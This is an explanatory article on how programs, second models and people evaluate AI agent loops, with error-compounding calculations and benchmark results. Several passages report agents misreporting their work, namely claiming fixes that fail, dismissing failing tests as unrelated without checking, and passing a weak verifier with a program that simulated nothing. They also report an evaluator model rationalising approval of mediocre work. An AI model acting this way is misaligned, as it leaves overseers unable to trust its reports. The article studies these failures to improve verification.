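# Independent evaluators for AI agent loops: deterministic checks, second-model review and human sign-off

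## Agent loops and the evaluators that check them

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a database, and works in a cycle called the agent loop. The model takes an action, receives a result, and acts again until some rule ends the loop. The proposer is whatever produces the work inside the loop. The evaluator, which can be a program, a second language model or a person, judges that work and so decides whether the loop continues, repairs something or stops. The simplest agents have no separate evaluator, and the proposer judges its own work.

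Some companies now let agents write and merge code that no person has read, so the evaluator's accuracy matters a great deal. Later steps build on any mistake the evaluator accepts, and the agent wastes time and money trying to fix good work that the evaluator rejects.

### One loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, or a final message to the user. After a tool call, the harness executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the final message. Nothing in this basic loop checks that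 message, so if the model reports that it fixed a bug, the turn ends even if the bug is still there.

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to stop its payment system from charging customers twice. This happens when the server charges a customer's card but the connection drops before the reply reaches the customer's phone. The phone sends the payment request again, and the server charges the card again. Sion and April (2026) use this requirement as an example in *Who Verifies the Builder?* and word it as "Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction". That sentence is the specification, meaning the statement of what the work must do, as distinct from the proposer's reading of it.

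The agent finds that every payment request carries an identifier, so it changes the server to record each identifier and ignore any request that repeats one. It then writes a test that sends the same request twice. The test produces a single charge, and the agent reports success. But the shop's phone app generates a new identifier for every attempt, so the server treats a real retry as a new purchase and the customer still pays twice. The test missed the bug because it relied on the same wrong assumption as the code, that a retry carries the old identifier.

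### Where an evaluator sits and what it returns

An evaluator can review an action before the agent takes it. For example, the agent might want to run a script on the live database to refund earlier duplicates. OpenAI's documentation describes an auto-review mode in Codex for such cases. When the agent needs to leave its sandbox, the restricted area where it may work freely, a separate reviewer agent allows or denies the action and explains why. If the reviewer denies it, the main agent has to find a safer route or stop and ask.

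Other evaluators judge results. A test suite can run after every edit and return any failures to the agent. A grader can then compare the finished change with the original request, and an engineer can decide whether to release it. If an evaluator catches the identifier mistake after the first edit, fixing it takes one more edit, but the shop owes refunds if customers are the first to notice.

The simplest verdict is accept or reject, but an agent that receives only a rejection has to guess what to fix. Most designs return more information. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can set a completion condition with the `/goal` command. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation and returns one of three verdicts (not yet met, met, or impossible) with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the reason guides the next turn. A grader can also return a score. In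 *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals*, Kundel and Chua (2026) have a model produce an overall pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100, and a note on each check.

A counterexample is even more useful because it is a concrete case in which the work fails. For the payment fix, it would be to send a payment, let it time out, retry, and find two transactions in the database. Sion and April would give the proposer the counterexample and the requirement it violates, but not the test code. An agent that can read the test may write code that satisfies the test and little else.

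Finally, a critique lists problems in words. In UT Austin's course slides, *Models should verify each other*, each finding has a location, a class and a severity, and the proposer must answer every finding exactly once. The proposer may push back with evidence, such as an existing test that already covers the case, and the reviewer verifies that evidence in the next round. If a serious objection remains after the last permitted round, a human decides, because reaching the round limit does not mean the work has passed. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* makes the same distinction. It documents a grading feature that allows three rounds by default and twenty at most, and returns "max_iterations_reached" when a loop runs out of rounds and "satisfied" only when the work meets the criteria.

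### Programs, models and people as evaluators

A deterministic check is a program that gives the same verdict on the same input, such as a test, a type check, a schema check (which confirms that data has the required shape) or a proof checker. For the payment fix, it could drive the real phone app, cut the connection after the charge, wait for the retry and count the rows in the transactions table. Counting rows is better than reading the agent's report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. These checks are fast, cheap and easy to debug. But they are also literal, so a test that expects one exact error message will fail a sound fix with different wording, and the shop's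 test suite will never find the identifier problem unless somebody thinks to test with the real app.

A model grader is a language model used as an evaluator. It receives the change, the specification and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria to judge one by one. It can catch problems that nobody wrote a test for. Given access to the phone app's code, for example, it might notice the fresh identifiers. But it might also read the agent's tidy explanation and accept the change. Its verdict can vary from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate such graders against human experts.

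Human sign-off means that the loop must get a person's approval before an action, a merge or a release. An engineer at the shop may remember how the phone app behaves, or know that the finance department would rather lose a sale than charge anyone twice. Anthropic rates human grading as the gold standard for quality but says it is expensive and slow. That rating fits an expert who examines the work carefully better than it fits an engineer who is approving the fortieth change of the day.

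### The generate-and-evaluate pattern

Pairing a model that writes with a model that judges became a standard recipe in December 2024, when Anthropic's *Building effective agents* described an "evaluator-optimizer" workflow. One model call generates a response, another evaluates it and gives feedback, and the two repeat. The post gave two signs that the pattern suits a task: a person's feedback demonstrably improves the model's output, and a model can provide similar feedback. Its examples were literary translation and complex searches. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted the accompanying code sample, in which one prompt writes code and another reviews it until the reviewer is satisfied. The post also stressed that agents need "ground truth" from the environment at each step, such as the result of running the code, and noted that developers commonly add a stopping condition,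 such as a maximum number of rounds.

By 2026 the laboratories had built the pattern into their harnesses. In March an engineer at Anthropic described a system that builds whole applications with three agents: a planner that expands a one-line request into a specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that clicks through the running application as a user would. The engineer added the evaluator because models praised their own work even when a human could see that it was mediocre. In early runs the evaluator found real problems but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway, and its grading looked reasonable only after several rounds of prompt changes. The engineer still judged it easier to tune a separate evaluator than to make a generator critical of its own output.

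The engineer compared the full three-agent system with a single agent on one request, to build a tool for making retro video games. The full system produced a playable game at over twenty times the cost, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls. This is only one comparison, and the full system also had a planner and a longer specification, so the improvement cannot be credited to the evaluator alone. When a stronger model came out, the engineer reduced the evaluator to a single pass at the end of the run and concluded that it is worth its cost only on tasks the current model cannot do reliably alone.

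In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reported that a separate grader with a written rubric raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The 10-point gain was the best case, and Anthropic ran the tests itself. A rise in task success also does not show how often the grader accepted bad work.

OpenAI's guidance puts more weight on execution. Kundel and Chua start with deterministic checks, such as whether the agent ran the install command or whether the file exists, and add a model grader for style and structure that rules cannot capture. OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* (2026) works through an example of a loop that repairs outdated programming tutorials. The loop runs each repaired tutorial from start to finish, passes the result to a model grader, and accepts the tutorial only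 if the run succeeded and the grader approved. Any failures become the input to the next repair.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, went furthest. The OpenAI team had Codex write all of an internal product, about a million lines, and revise each change until every agent reviewer approved it. Humans could review changes but did not have to. Lopopolo defends the light gates by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that they would be irresponsible where output is low. The argument is reasonable for an internal tool but applies poorly to the payment system, where a correction means finding and refunding every customer who paid twice.

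### Misses, false alarms and Youden's J

An evaluator can err by accepting wrong work, called a miss, or by rejecting correct work, called a false alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop collects 200 attempted fixes, and an exhaustive investigation later finds 160 correct and 40 wrong. The shop then compares these findings with an evaluator's verdicts.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
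|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes | 152 | 8 (false alarms) | 160 |
| Wrong fixes | 10 (misses) | 30 | 40 |

The evaluator gave the right verdict 182 times out of 200, or 91%. That sounds good until one notices that an evaluator that accepts everything would score 80%. Youden's J corrects for this. It is the share of correct work that the evaluator accepts minus the share of wrong work that it accepts:

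J = 152/160 − 10/40 = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70

A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. One that accepts everything has a J of 0, and one that decides by coin toss has a J of 0 on average.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on measuring model graders, also interprets J as the slope of the line relating the share of work an evaluator accepts to the share that is correct. For this evaluator, the accepted share is 0.25 + 0.70x, where x is the true share of correct work. If one agent is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the evaluator accepts 81% of the first agent's work and 67% of the second's, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. The calculation requires only accept-or-reject verdicts, so it works equally well for model graders and human reviewers. For a grader that returns a score, *Balanced Accuracy* recommends setting the pass mark where J is highest.

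J has two limits in a loop. First, it weighs both kinds of error equally. A stricter evaluator that accepts 75% of correct fixes and 5% of wrong ones also has a J of 0.70, but on the same 200 fixes it makes 2 misses and 40 false alarms. For payments, the stricter evaluator is probably better. Second, J doesn't measure how much of the accepted work is wrong, since this depends on the proposer. In the table, 10 of 162 accepted fixes are wrong, about 6%. If a weaker agent produces 40 correct fixes and 160 wrong ones, the same evaluator accepts 38 of the correct fixes and 40 of the wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted fixes are wrong.

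The two rates also depend on the proposer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) collected 413,562 verdicts by models on other models' answers to a multiple-choice test, and computed both rates separately for every pairing of answering model and judging model. An evaluator may be good at catching one proposer's mistakes and poor at catching another's. The relevant measure inside a loop is therefore the conditional miss rate, which is, among the errors that this proposer made and earlier checks let through, the share the evaluator also accepts.

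### Separate is not the same as independent

The `/goal` evaluator in Claude Code is a different model from the one doing the work, but it runs no commands and opens no files. Anthropic explains that it judges the condition only from what the working model has put into the conversation. If the shop's condition is "all payment tests pass", the agent can run its own test and show a passing result. The evaluator then correctly returns "met", even though the shop still charges customers twice.

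Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends a reviewer with fresh context, meaning a new session that does not include the conversation that produced the work. This keeps the reviewer from picking up the proposer's assumptions from that conversation, but it may still absorb them from the proposer's tests and code comments, or share them because both models learned the same habits from similar training data.

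Engineers of critical software faced the same problem long before language models. The standard IEEE 1012, whose current edition is IEEE (2025), distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Roughly, the people who verify a system should form their own understanding of the problem, decide for themselves what to examine and report, and have a budget that the developers do not control. Sion and April adapt these requirements to agents. In their version, the verifier does not share the proposer's conversation or reasoning, cannot be started, configured or stopped by the proposer's loop, and gains nothing from a passing result. The US National Academies called independence the most misunderstood feature of this kind of verification.

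All three describe how an organisation arranges the work. How much a second evaluator adds depends on a different property, statistical independence. Suppose two evaluators each accept 10 of the shop's 40 wrong fixes. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same wrong fix only 2 or 3 times in 40. If they miss the same cases, both will accept all 10, and the second evaluator will catch nothing new. Errors that coincide more often than chance would predict are called correlated errors. Sion and April note that Knight and Leveson found them even between independently developed versions of a program. A reviewer with its own model, manager and budget will still approve the payment fix if it also assumes that a retry carries the old identifier.

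## How undetected errors compound across steps

The payment fix went wrong at a single step, but agents often work through dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result, and most steps build on earlier ones. A short calculation shows how much the evaluator's miss rate matters over a chain that long.

### The basic model

Suppose the proposer makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and the evaluator accepts a mistake with probability m, the conditional miss rate. Suppose also that the proposer repairs every mistake the evaluator catches. A step then leaves an undetected error only if the proposer makes a mistake and the evaluator accepts it, which has probability e × m. If the steps are independent, a chain of n steps ends clean, with no undetected errors, with probability

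(1 − em)^n

For a proposer that makes a mistake in 5% of steps, this gives:

| Evaluator | m | Undetected errors per step (em) | Clean after 20 steps | Clean after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Misses most errors | 80% | 4% | 44% | 13% |
| Catches most errors | 20% | 1% | 82% | 61% |

The rate of undetected errors per step is the proposer's error rate, e, multiplied by the evaluator's miss rate, m, so halving either one helps equally. An evaluator that catches one error in five is barely better than none. If the proposer errs on about 5% of steps, m has to be about 5% for 95% of 20-step chains to finish without an undetected error.

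### Shared assumptions raise the miss rate

A shop that measures its evaluator's average accuracy can easily put the wrong m into this formula. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it tests the evaluator on 1,000 finished fixes, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. Eighty of the wrong fixes contain ordinary slips, such as a crash on an empty field. The other 20 rely on the assumption that a retried payment carries its old identifier, and the evaluator relies on the same assumption. The evaluator accepts 8 of the slips and 18 of the identifier mistakes, and it rejects 18 correct fixes. It is therefore right on 956 of the 1,000 fixes, but it accepts 26 of the 100 wrong ones, a miss rate of 26%.

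In the real loop, the agent runs its own tests first. They catch 70 of the 80 slips, which the agent repairs, but miss all 20 identifier mistakes because the tests rest on the same assumption. The evaluator therefore sees 30 errors. It accepts 1 of the 10 remaining slips and 18 of the 20 identifier mistakes, so its conditional miss rate is 63%. If errors reach the evaluator in 5% of steps, the shop expects 77% of its 20-step chains to finish without an undetected error, but only 53% do. The tests are still worth running because they reduce the total number of errors that get through, although most of the errors they leave behind are the kind this evaluator is worst at catching.

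*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of doing economic theory with language models, raises the same concern about proofs. In this method, Codex tries to break each claim, but a flawed lemma that both the proposer and Codex accept would go undetected. A claim that Codex fails to break is therefore better supported but still unproven.

### After the first undetected error

In a real chain, a step is more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,400 agent runs on software and computer-use tasks, with each step labelled right or wrong. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software work and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Part of this increase probably comes from hard tasks, where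 an agent would make several mistakes anyway, and part from agents that repeat a failing command.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query or a wrong guess about the cause of a bug, stays in the agent's working material. Later steps reuse it as if it were correct, so the final result can be internally consistent and still wrong.

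This dependence does not change the chance that a chain finishes without errors. Every step in such a chain builds on correct work, so the formula needs only the error rate under that condition. Once a chain does go wrong, dependence leads to further errors and makes the chain harder to repair. The failure is often hard to detect from the last step, which looked correct on its own in 84% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined.

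### Retrying until the evaluator accepts

The basic model also holds only if the proposer fixes whatever the evaluator catches. Many loops send the work back until it passes. If an error has a 40% chance of passing each review and the proposer never fixes it, the chance that it passes at least once in five reviews is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%.

That figure overstates the problem because it assumes each verdict is independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight model graders, so some errors pass almost every time and others rarely do. Iyengar therefore gives each piece of work its own chance of acceptance. If 40% of errors always pass and the rest never do, 40% get through however often the loop retries. If the chances vary widely between 0 and 1 (a beta distribution with mean 0.4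 and concentration 1), 66% of errors get through within five tries. An agent that rewrites its code and explanation between tries probably gets more varied verdicts than one that resubmits the same text.

Most proposers do repair some errors. If each attempt at repair works with probability r, and the loop continues until the evaluator accepts, the share of errors that it eventually accepts is

m / (m + r − mr)

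With m = 20% and r = 30%, this comes to 45%, so an evaluator that misses one error in five at each review ends up missing nearly half. The share of clean 20-step chains drops from 82% to 63%. This calculation again assumes that the verdicts are independent and that the number of rounds is unlimited. A loop that hands the work to a person after two or three rejections avoids much of this increase in missed errors.

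Starting from scratch after each rejection has a limit too. Iyengar shows that if a loop draws new attempts until the evaluator accepts one, the chance of ending with a correct result within N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that the evaluator accepts it at all. Take the evaluator from the earlier payment table, which accepts 95% of correct fixes and 25% of wrong ones, and a hard step that the agent gets right only 20% of the time. Then a is 0.19 and s is 0.39. One attempt succeeds 19% of the time and five attempts 45%, but no number of attempts can get past 49%.

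Rerunning the evaluator on unchanged work is riskier still. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if a pipeline repeats an unreliable verification until it passes and keeps no record of the attempts, its accepted work fills with results that passed by chance. It treats a rerun as legitimate if the record shows that only the computing environment changed, not the work or the verifier.

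### BOBA-Bench: single requests against chains

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) directly tested how errors compound across steps in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. A language model wrote the specification for each request from the tests the project's developers had added at that point. The agents worked only from the specifications, and the developers' tests served as hidden tests, which the proposer never sees.

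Each request started a new conversation, with the code as the previous request had left it. After each submission, a separate program ran the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never received the results, and the next request followed whether or not the tests passed. Ten models each attempted every chain of requests eight times.

On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of chains, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 39%. On a stricter count, which also required every request to pass at its own step and no passing test to fail later, the average was just under 40%.

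The strict figure is close to the 36% that the basic model gives for a 5% error rate over 20 steps with no evaluator. Cuadron and Gupta also made this comparison for each model separately. They measured how often a chain with no earlier failures had its first one, which was 3% to 6% per request, and compounded that rate over 20 requests. Each result was within 3 percentage points of that model's strict score. The rates come from the same chains, so this does not test the formula on new data, but it does show that chains fail at a fairly steady rate, with no sudden increase at a certain length.

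BOBA-Bench reports several completion figures that seem to conflict:

| What counts | Completion |
|---|---|
| Requests taken one at a time | 95% on average |
| Requests in a chain, up to its first broken test | 77–89%, depending on the model |
| All requests in a chain | 66–84% |
| Whole chains, judged on the final code | 39–67% |
| Whole chains, strict count | 28–56% |

The request figures differ because of how the grader treats old mistakes. Within a chain, a requirement that the agent misses counts against every later request until the agent fixes it. For example, an agent that misses request 4, never fixes it and does everything else perfectly gets credit for only 3 of its 20 requests. Stopping the count at the first broken test removes some of these carried failures, so that figure is higher. The 95% figure excludes all of them and matches the 93% to 97% that the models scored when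 working on the developers' own verified code.

### Who wrote the code, and whether it was right

Agents in a chain build on code they wrote themselves, so poor code might explain the drop. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of the starting code, both of which had passed the hidden tests. The project's developers wrote one version, and the agent wrote the other, retrying until it passed. Success rates differed by 1 point on average and by no more than 4 points for any model. But every model failed to produce usable starting code for at least 40 of the 140 projects, so the comparison covers only work the agents could get right.

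In the next test, five models continued from a mistake that nobody had reported. Their failure rate on the following request was, on average, 18 percentage points higher than after verified work. This figure excludes failures carried over from the earlier mistake.

Requests that follow a mistake might fail more often because they are harder. As a control, three of the models attempted the same requests on the developers' code. They failed 6% to 14% of the time there, compared with 22% to 29% on the code that contained the mistake. The difference was 19 points for Kimi K3, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 9 for Claude Fable 5, though the last could be chance. So undetected mistakes make later work worse, but the raw 18-point difference overstates the effect for some models.

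For example, in a project called cleo, request 8 asked for three markers, each of which would register a function as a command, and GPT-5.6 added them correctly. Request 9 asked for the markers to work in combination. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 saw that the latest commit had only just added the markers, concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve, and redesigned them. Two tests from request 8 then failed and stayed broken for the rest of the chain. The new test passed, so an evaluator that ran only the new tests would have accepted the work. In 38.5% of first failures, as here, all the new request's tests passed and only earlier behaviour broke.

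### A single message after each failure

Next, Cuadron and Gupta added what amounts to a perfect detector. Whenever a request left hidden tests failing, the agent received a message saying only that external verification had failed, and it had one chance to repair the work before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models they could be due to chance. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test began to fail. No ordinary evaluator would detect failures this reliably. In a separate experiment, models that reviewed finished work did barely better than chance.

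Completion rose so little because the agents often failed to fix errors they knew about. In a related experiment, five models repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes after a single message. Each chain ran as one conversation and counted as complete only if every request passed, either on the first attempt or after one repair.

These figures provide a check on the basic model. If the evaluator catches every error but only a fraction r of repairs succeed, each step leaves an error with probability e(1 − r), and a chain of n steps ends without errors with probability (1 − e(1 − r))^n. The table compares this prediction with the actual result, using the value of e from each model's score without messages.

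| Model | Chains complete, no messages | Mistakes repaired | Predicted with messages | Observed with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 66% | 45% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 45% | 70% | 68% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 29% | 60% | at least 56% |
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 30% | 56% | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | 37% | 45% | 41% |

All the predictions are within about 4 points of the observed scores. The repair rates come partly from the same failures as those scores, so this is a consistency check, not an independent test. Still, it suggests that the formula should include the repair rate as well as the miss rate.

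Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than it did on verified code. Starting a new conversation on the broken code, without the rejection message, did not help. When the message also named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 46% of their mistakes in one round, up from about 30%. Repeating the message without that detail took roughly three rounds to reach the same rate. This supports returning a counterexample along with the rejection.

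### The cost of wrong rejections

False alarms trigger repairs to work that was already correct, an effect the basic formula leaves out. Cuadron and Gupta measured it on 100 chains by rejecting correct submissions at random. When they rejected one in ten, the completion rate was at most 2 points lower than with a perfect evaluator. When they rejected half, GPT-5.6 fell from 60% to 47% and GPT-6 Astra from 64% to 53%. With no evaluator, the two models completed 44% and 49%. About 98% of the needless repairs left the work passing, but at the higher rate each chain contains so many repairs that the few harmful ones add up.

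Those agents still had the conversation in which they wrote the code. When agents made repairs in a new conversation and one in ten correct submissions was rejected, 3.5% to 11.4% of the needless repairs broke a working test. Claude Opus 5.5, also repairing in a new conversation, lost its entire gain when half of the correct submissions were rejected. Random rejections may also be less harmful than real ones, since a real evaluator can reject the same correct work every time and give a persuasive but wrong reason.

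A weaker proposer does far worse. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model that answered only 28% of 1,319 questions correctly retried 540 answers that a detector had flagged as wrong. The detector was right about 473 of them, but the retries fixed only 58 of those and spoiled 50 of the 67 correct answers, for a net gain of 8. This model simply produced a new answer each time, whereas a coding agent can rerun its program and leave working code alone.

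### How far to trust the BOBA-Bench numbers

The projects are all in Python, and many are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start. The hidden tests measure whether code matches fixed expectations, but not whether a user would be satisfied with it. Language models wrote and audited the specifications, and no human has reviewed them yet.

Flawed tests probably caused some of the recorded failures. A model re-examined the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (about one in six) to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it, so the agents' true error rate is likely somewhat lower than reported. Still, nearly all the failed requests were at least possible, since another model or another attempt passed 96% of them when it started from correct code.

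### FeatureArc: errors that agents never notice

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 73 software features, each developed over 2 to 10 stages. The features came from projects in four programming languages, and the median stage changed 426 lines of source code. Unlike in BOBA-Bench, the agent kept the same conversation throughout, so it could look back at its earlier work. Again, it received no results from the hidden tests.

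The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. The next stage's new behaviour worked 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed, but only 22.6% of the time after one that failed. Hard features could produce this gap without compounding, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. The rates were then 72.6% and 29.0%, so the gap barely narrowed. Agents that failed the earlier stage may still have been weaker in general, but all ten agents showed the drop.

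In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of them. Three language models assigned these labels by majority vote, and a human who independently labelled a sample of 60 agreed with them on 56.

Agents also explained away visible warnings. In 321 of the 367 stages where the agent's last test run failed, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this in only 23 cases, by running the same test on the code from before the stage. The explanation was not always wrong, since 45% of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. But without running the test on the earlier code, neither the agent nor an evaluator that reads its report can tell an old failure from a new one.

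### What weakens compounding

Errors do less damage if later steps repair them. In BOBA-Bench, 27% of the tests that failed at some point passed again later, and 360 of 1,697 broken chains recovered completely. This is why more chains pass on their final code than on the strict count. Recovery was much rarer in FeatureArc, where 14 of 525 runs with a failed stage ended with a working feature.

The basic model also matters less when steps do not depend on each other. If an agent repairs twenty unrelated tutorials and makes an undetected error in one, the other nineteen are still fine. The formula still gives the chance that all twenty are right, but the user may care more about the average. In BOBA-Bench, only some steps depend on earlier ones. About 27% of its later requests used no code introduced by an earlier request, and the longest line of dependent requests in a chain typically had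 6 links out of a possible 19. In FeatureArc, every stage extends the same feature. This may explain why a failure in FeatureArc cut the next stage's success by more than 40 points, compared with 9 to 19 points in BOBA-Bench's controlled comparison, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

Uneven difficulty also raises the share of chains that finish without an error. If half of an agent's chains have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 9%, the average is 5%, but 48% of 20-step chains finish without an error, compared with 36% if every chain had a 5% rate. Difficulty was uneven in BOBA-Bench. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the 280 chains, and none completed another 44. A single average error rate can therefore underestimate success on easy work and overestimate it on hard work.

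Finally, the environment can expose a mistake the agent missed. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents failed to notice their first mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or error message revealed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, since their environment rarely confirmed whether a fix had worked. The agents in BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc could also run code and read error messages. Most mistakes left in their submitted work had either produced no such signal or produced one that the agent dismissed. An evaluator has to catch these remaining mistakes.

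## Deterministic checks

Deterministic checks take the fewest resources of any way to catch a mistake that the agent overlooked. They range from format checks, which look only at the data's structure, to proofs that cover every possible input. Stronger checks cover more of a program's behaviour, but somebody has to specify that behaviour more exactly.

### Format checks, type checks and linters

The shop's schema check might require every payment request to contain an identifier, a currency code and an amount in whole cents. The server can read any request that passes, but the values may still be wrong. The phone app's retry, for example, passes because its new identifier has the same format as the old one.

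A type check reads the source code without running it and verifies that each operation receives the kind of value it accepts. For example, it fails if the agent's code passes an amount to a function that looks up identifiers. A linter searches the code for patterns that often cause problems, such as silently discarded errors. Passing both checks rules out these mistakes but doesn't show that the program does the right thing.

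Programmers can make type checks stronger by designing the types carefully. If the shop gave purchase identifiers and payment attempt identifiers different types, the check would reject code that confused the two. But whoever designs those types must already know what the agent missed, that one purchase can involve several payment attempts, each with its own identifier.

### Example tests

An example test runs the program on a chosen input or sequence of inputs and compares the result with the expected one. A pass proves only that the program behaves as expected in that case. The agent's payment test therefore proves something about repeated identifiers but not about retries from the phone app.

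SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks agents to fix real issues from open-source Python projects, uses two groups of example tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after, which shows that the fix broke nothing the tests cover. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that also requires tests written by the agent to fail on the original code, since a test that passes on broken code is no evidence of a fix. The agent's payment test would meet this requirement too, because the old server did charge twice when it received the same request twice.

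### Property-based tests and fuzzing

A property-based test replaces the single expected result with a rule that must hold for every input. A program then generates inputs, often thousands, and looks for one that breaks the rule. The shop's rule could be that charges never outnumber purchases, whatever the order of payments, dropped connections and retries. Fuzzing is similar, but it usually feeds in random or damaged data and checks for crashes. Both count as deterministic only if the test reuses the same random seed or saves the inputs it generated.

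A pass means that the rule held in every case the generator produced. If the generator simulates a retry by resending a stored request, it never produces a retry with a new identifier, so even ten thousand cases will repeat the mistake in the agent's single case.

Sion and April recommend generating forbidden sequences as well, such as refunding a payment that the shop never collected. An agent can also propose the rules. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers properties a piece of code should have and then tests them. The agent found bugs in the widely used Python packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. The team validated the bugs by hand before reporting them, which is sensible because an inferred property may be wrong.

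If a trusted version of a program exists, a check can test whether the new version gives the same results. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, had an agent build a set of tools for programming industrial controllers, then ran random programs through the new tools and a reference interpreter. The results matched for 298 of 300 programs.

### Checks of the resulting state

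A passing state check, such as a row count on the shop's transactions table, shows that this run left the right records. The card company may still have charged the customer a second time without the shop recording it, so a stronger check would also compare the table with the card company's records.

Liu and colleagues built strict checks of this kind into ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents restore broken scientific software or build engineering and business programs from a specification. For four of the business programs, the verifier handles every amount as a whole number of cents, tests its rules after every document, and counts a one-cent discrepancy as a failure.

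The verifier for their fluid-dynamics task was weaker because it accepted the program's reported accuracy instead of recomputing it from the program's output. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could therefore earn full marks. After discovering this, Liu and colleagues withdrew a claim that the task proved the agents had written real solvers, although the strongest agents had done so.

A state check also covers only the scenarios that somebody runs. Sion and April's sample report on the payment requirement lists simultaneous retries across several copies of the server as "not verified", because the test environment does not model them.

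### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker takes a program (or a model of it), a precisely stated property and a proof, then verifies every step of the proof. If the proof passes, the property holds for every input the statement covers, including those nobody thought to try. This means the proof's author doesn't have to be trusted. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

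Until recently, such proofs cost too much for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Its test programs feed data into a library and check for crashes. A fuzzer tries as many inputs as time allows, whereas the new proofs cover every input up to a size limit.

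EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux. Because the proofs concern compiled code, they do not rely on the compiler being correct. While writing them, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), which is more than any person could read. The checker goes through them, but people still need to read the stated properties and the model of the machine.

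A library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer, which these proofs do not address. They also do not cover code that the test programs never reach.

The payment fix shows how a valid proof can miss the point. Suppose the agent proves that, for every sequence of requests, the server charges each identifier at most once. The proof is correct, and customers still pay twice. Sion and April borrow a distinction from the software researchers Zave and Jackson that locates the gap. Correct software needs both of these to hold:

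P ⊨ S

S ∧ W ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means that the left side guarantees the right side. P is the program and S is the formal statement about it, here "one charge per identifier". R is what the shop requires, one charge per purchase, and W is the set of assumptions about the outside world, here that every retry reuses its old identifier. The agent proved the first line. The second line is also valid, since R follows from S and W together. But W is false, and the proof does not test it against the phone app. If S counted charges per purchase and included an accurate model of the app, the agent could not prove it for this fix.

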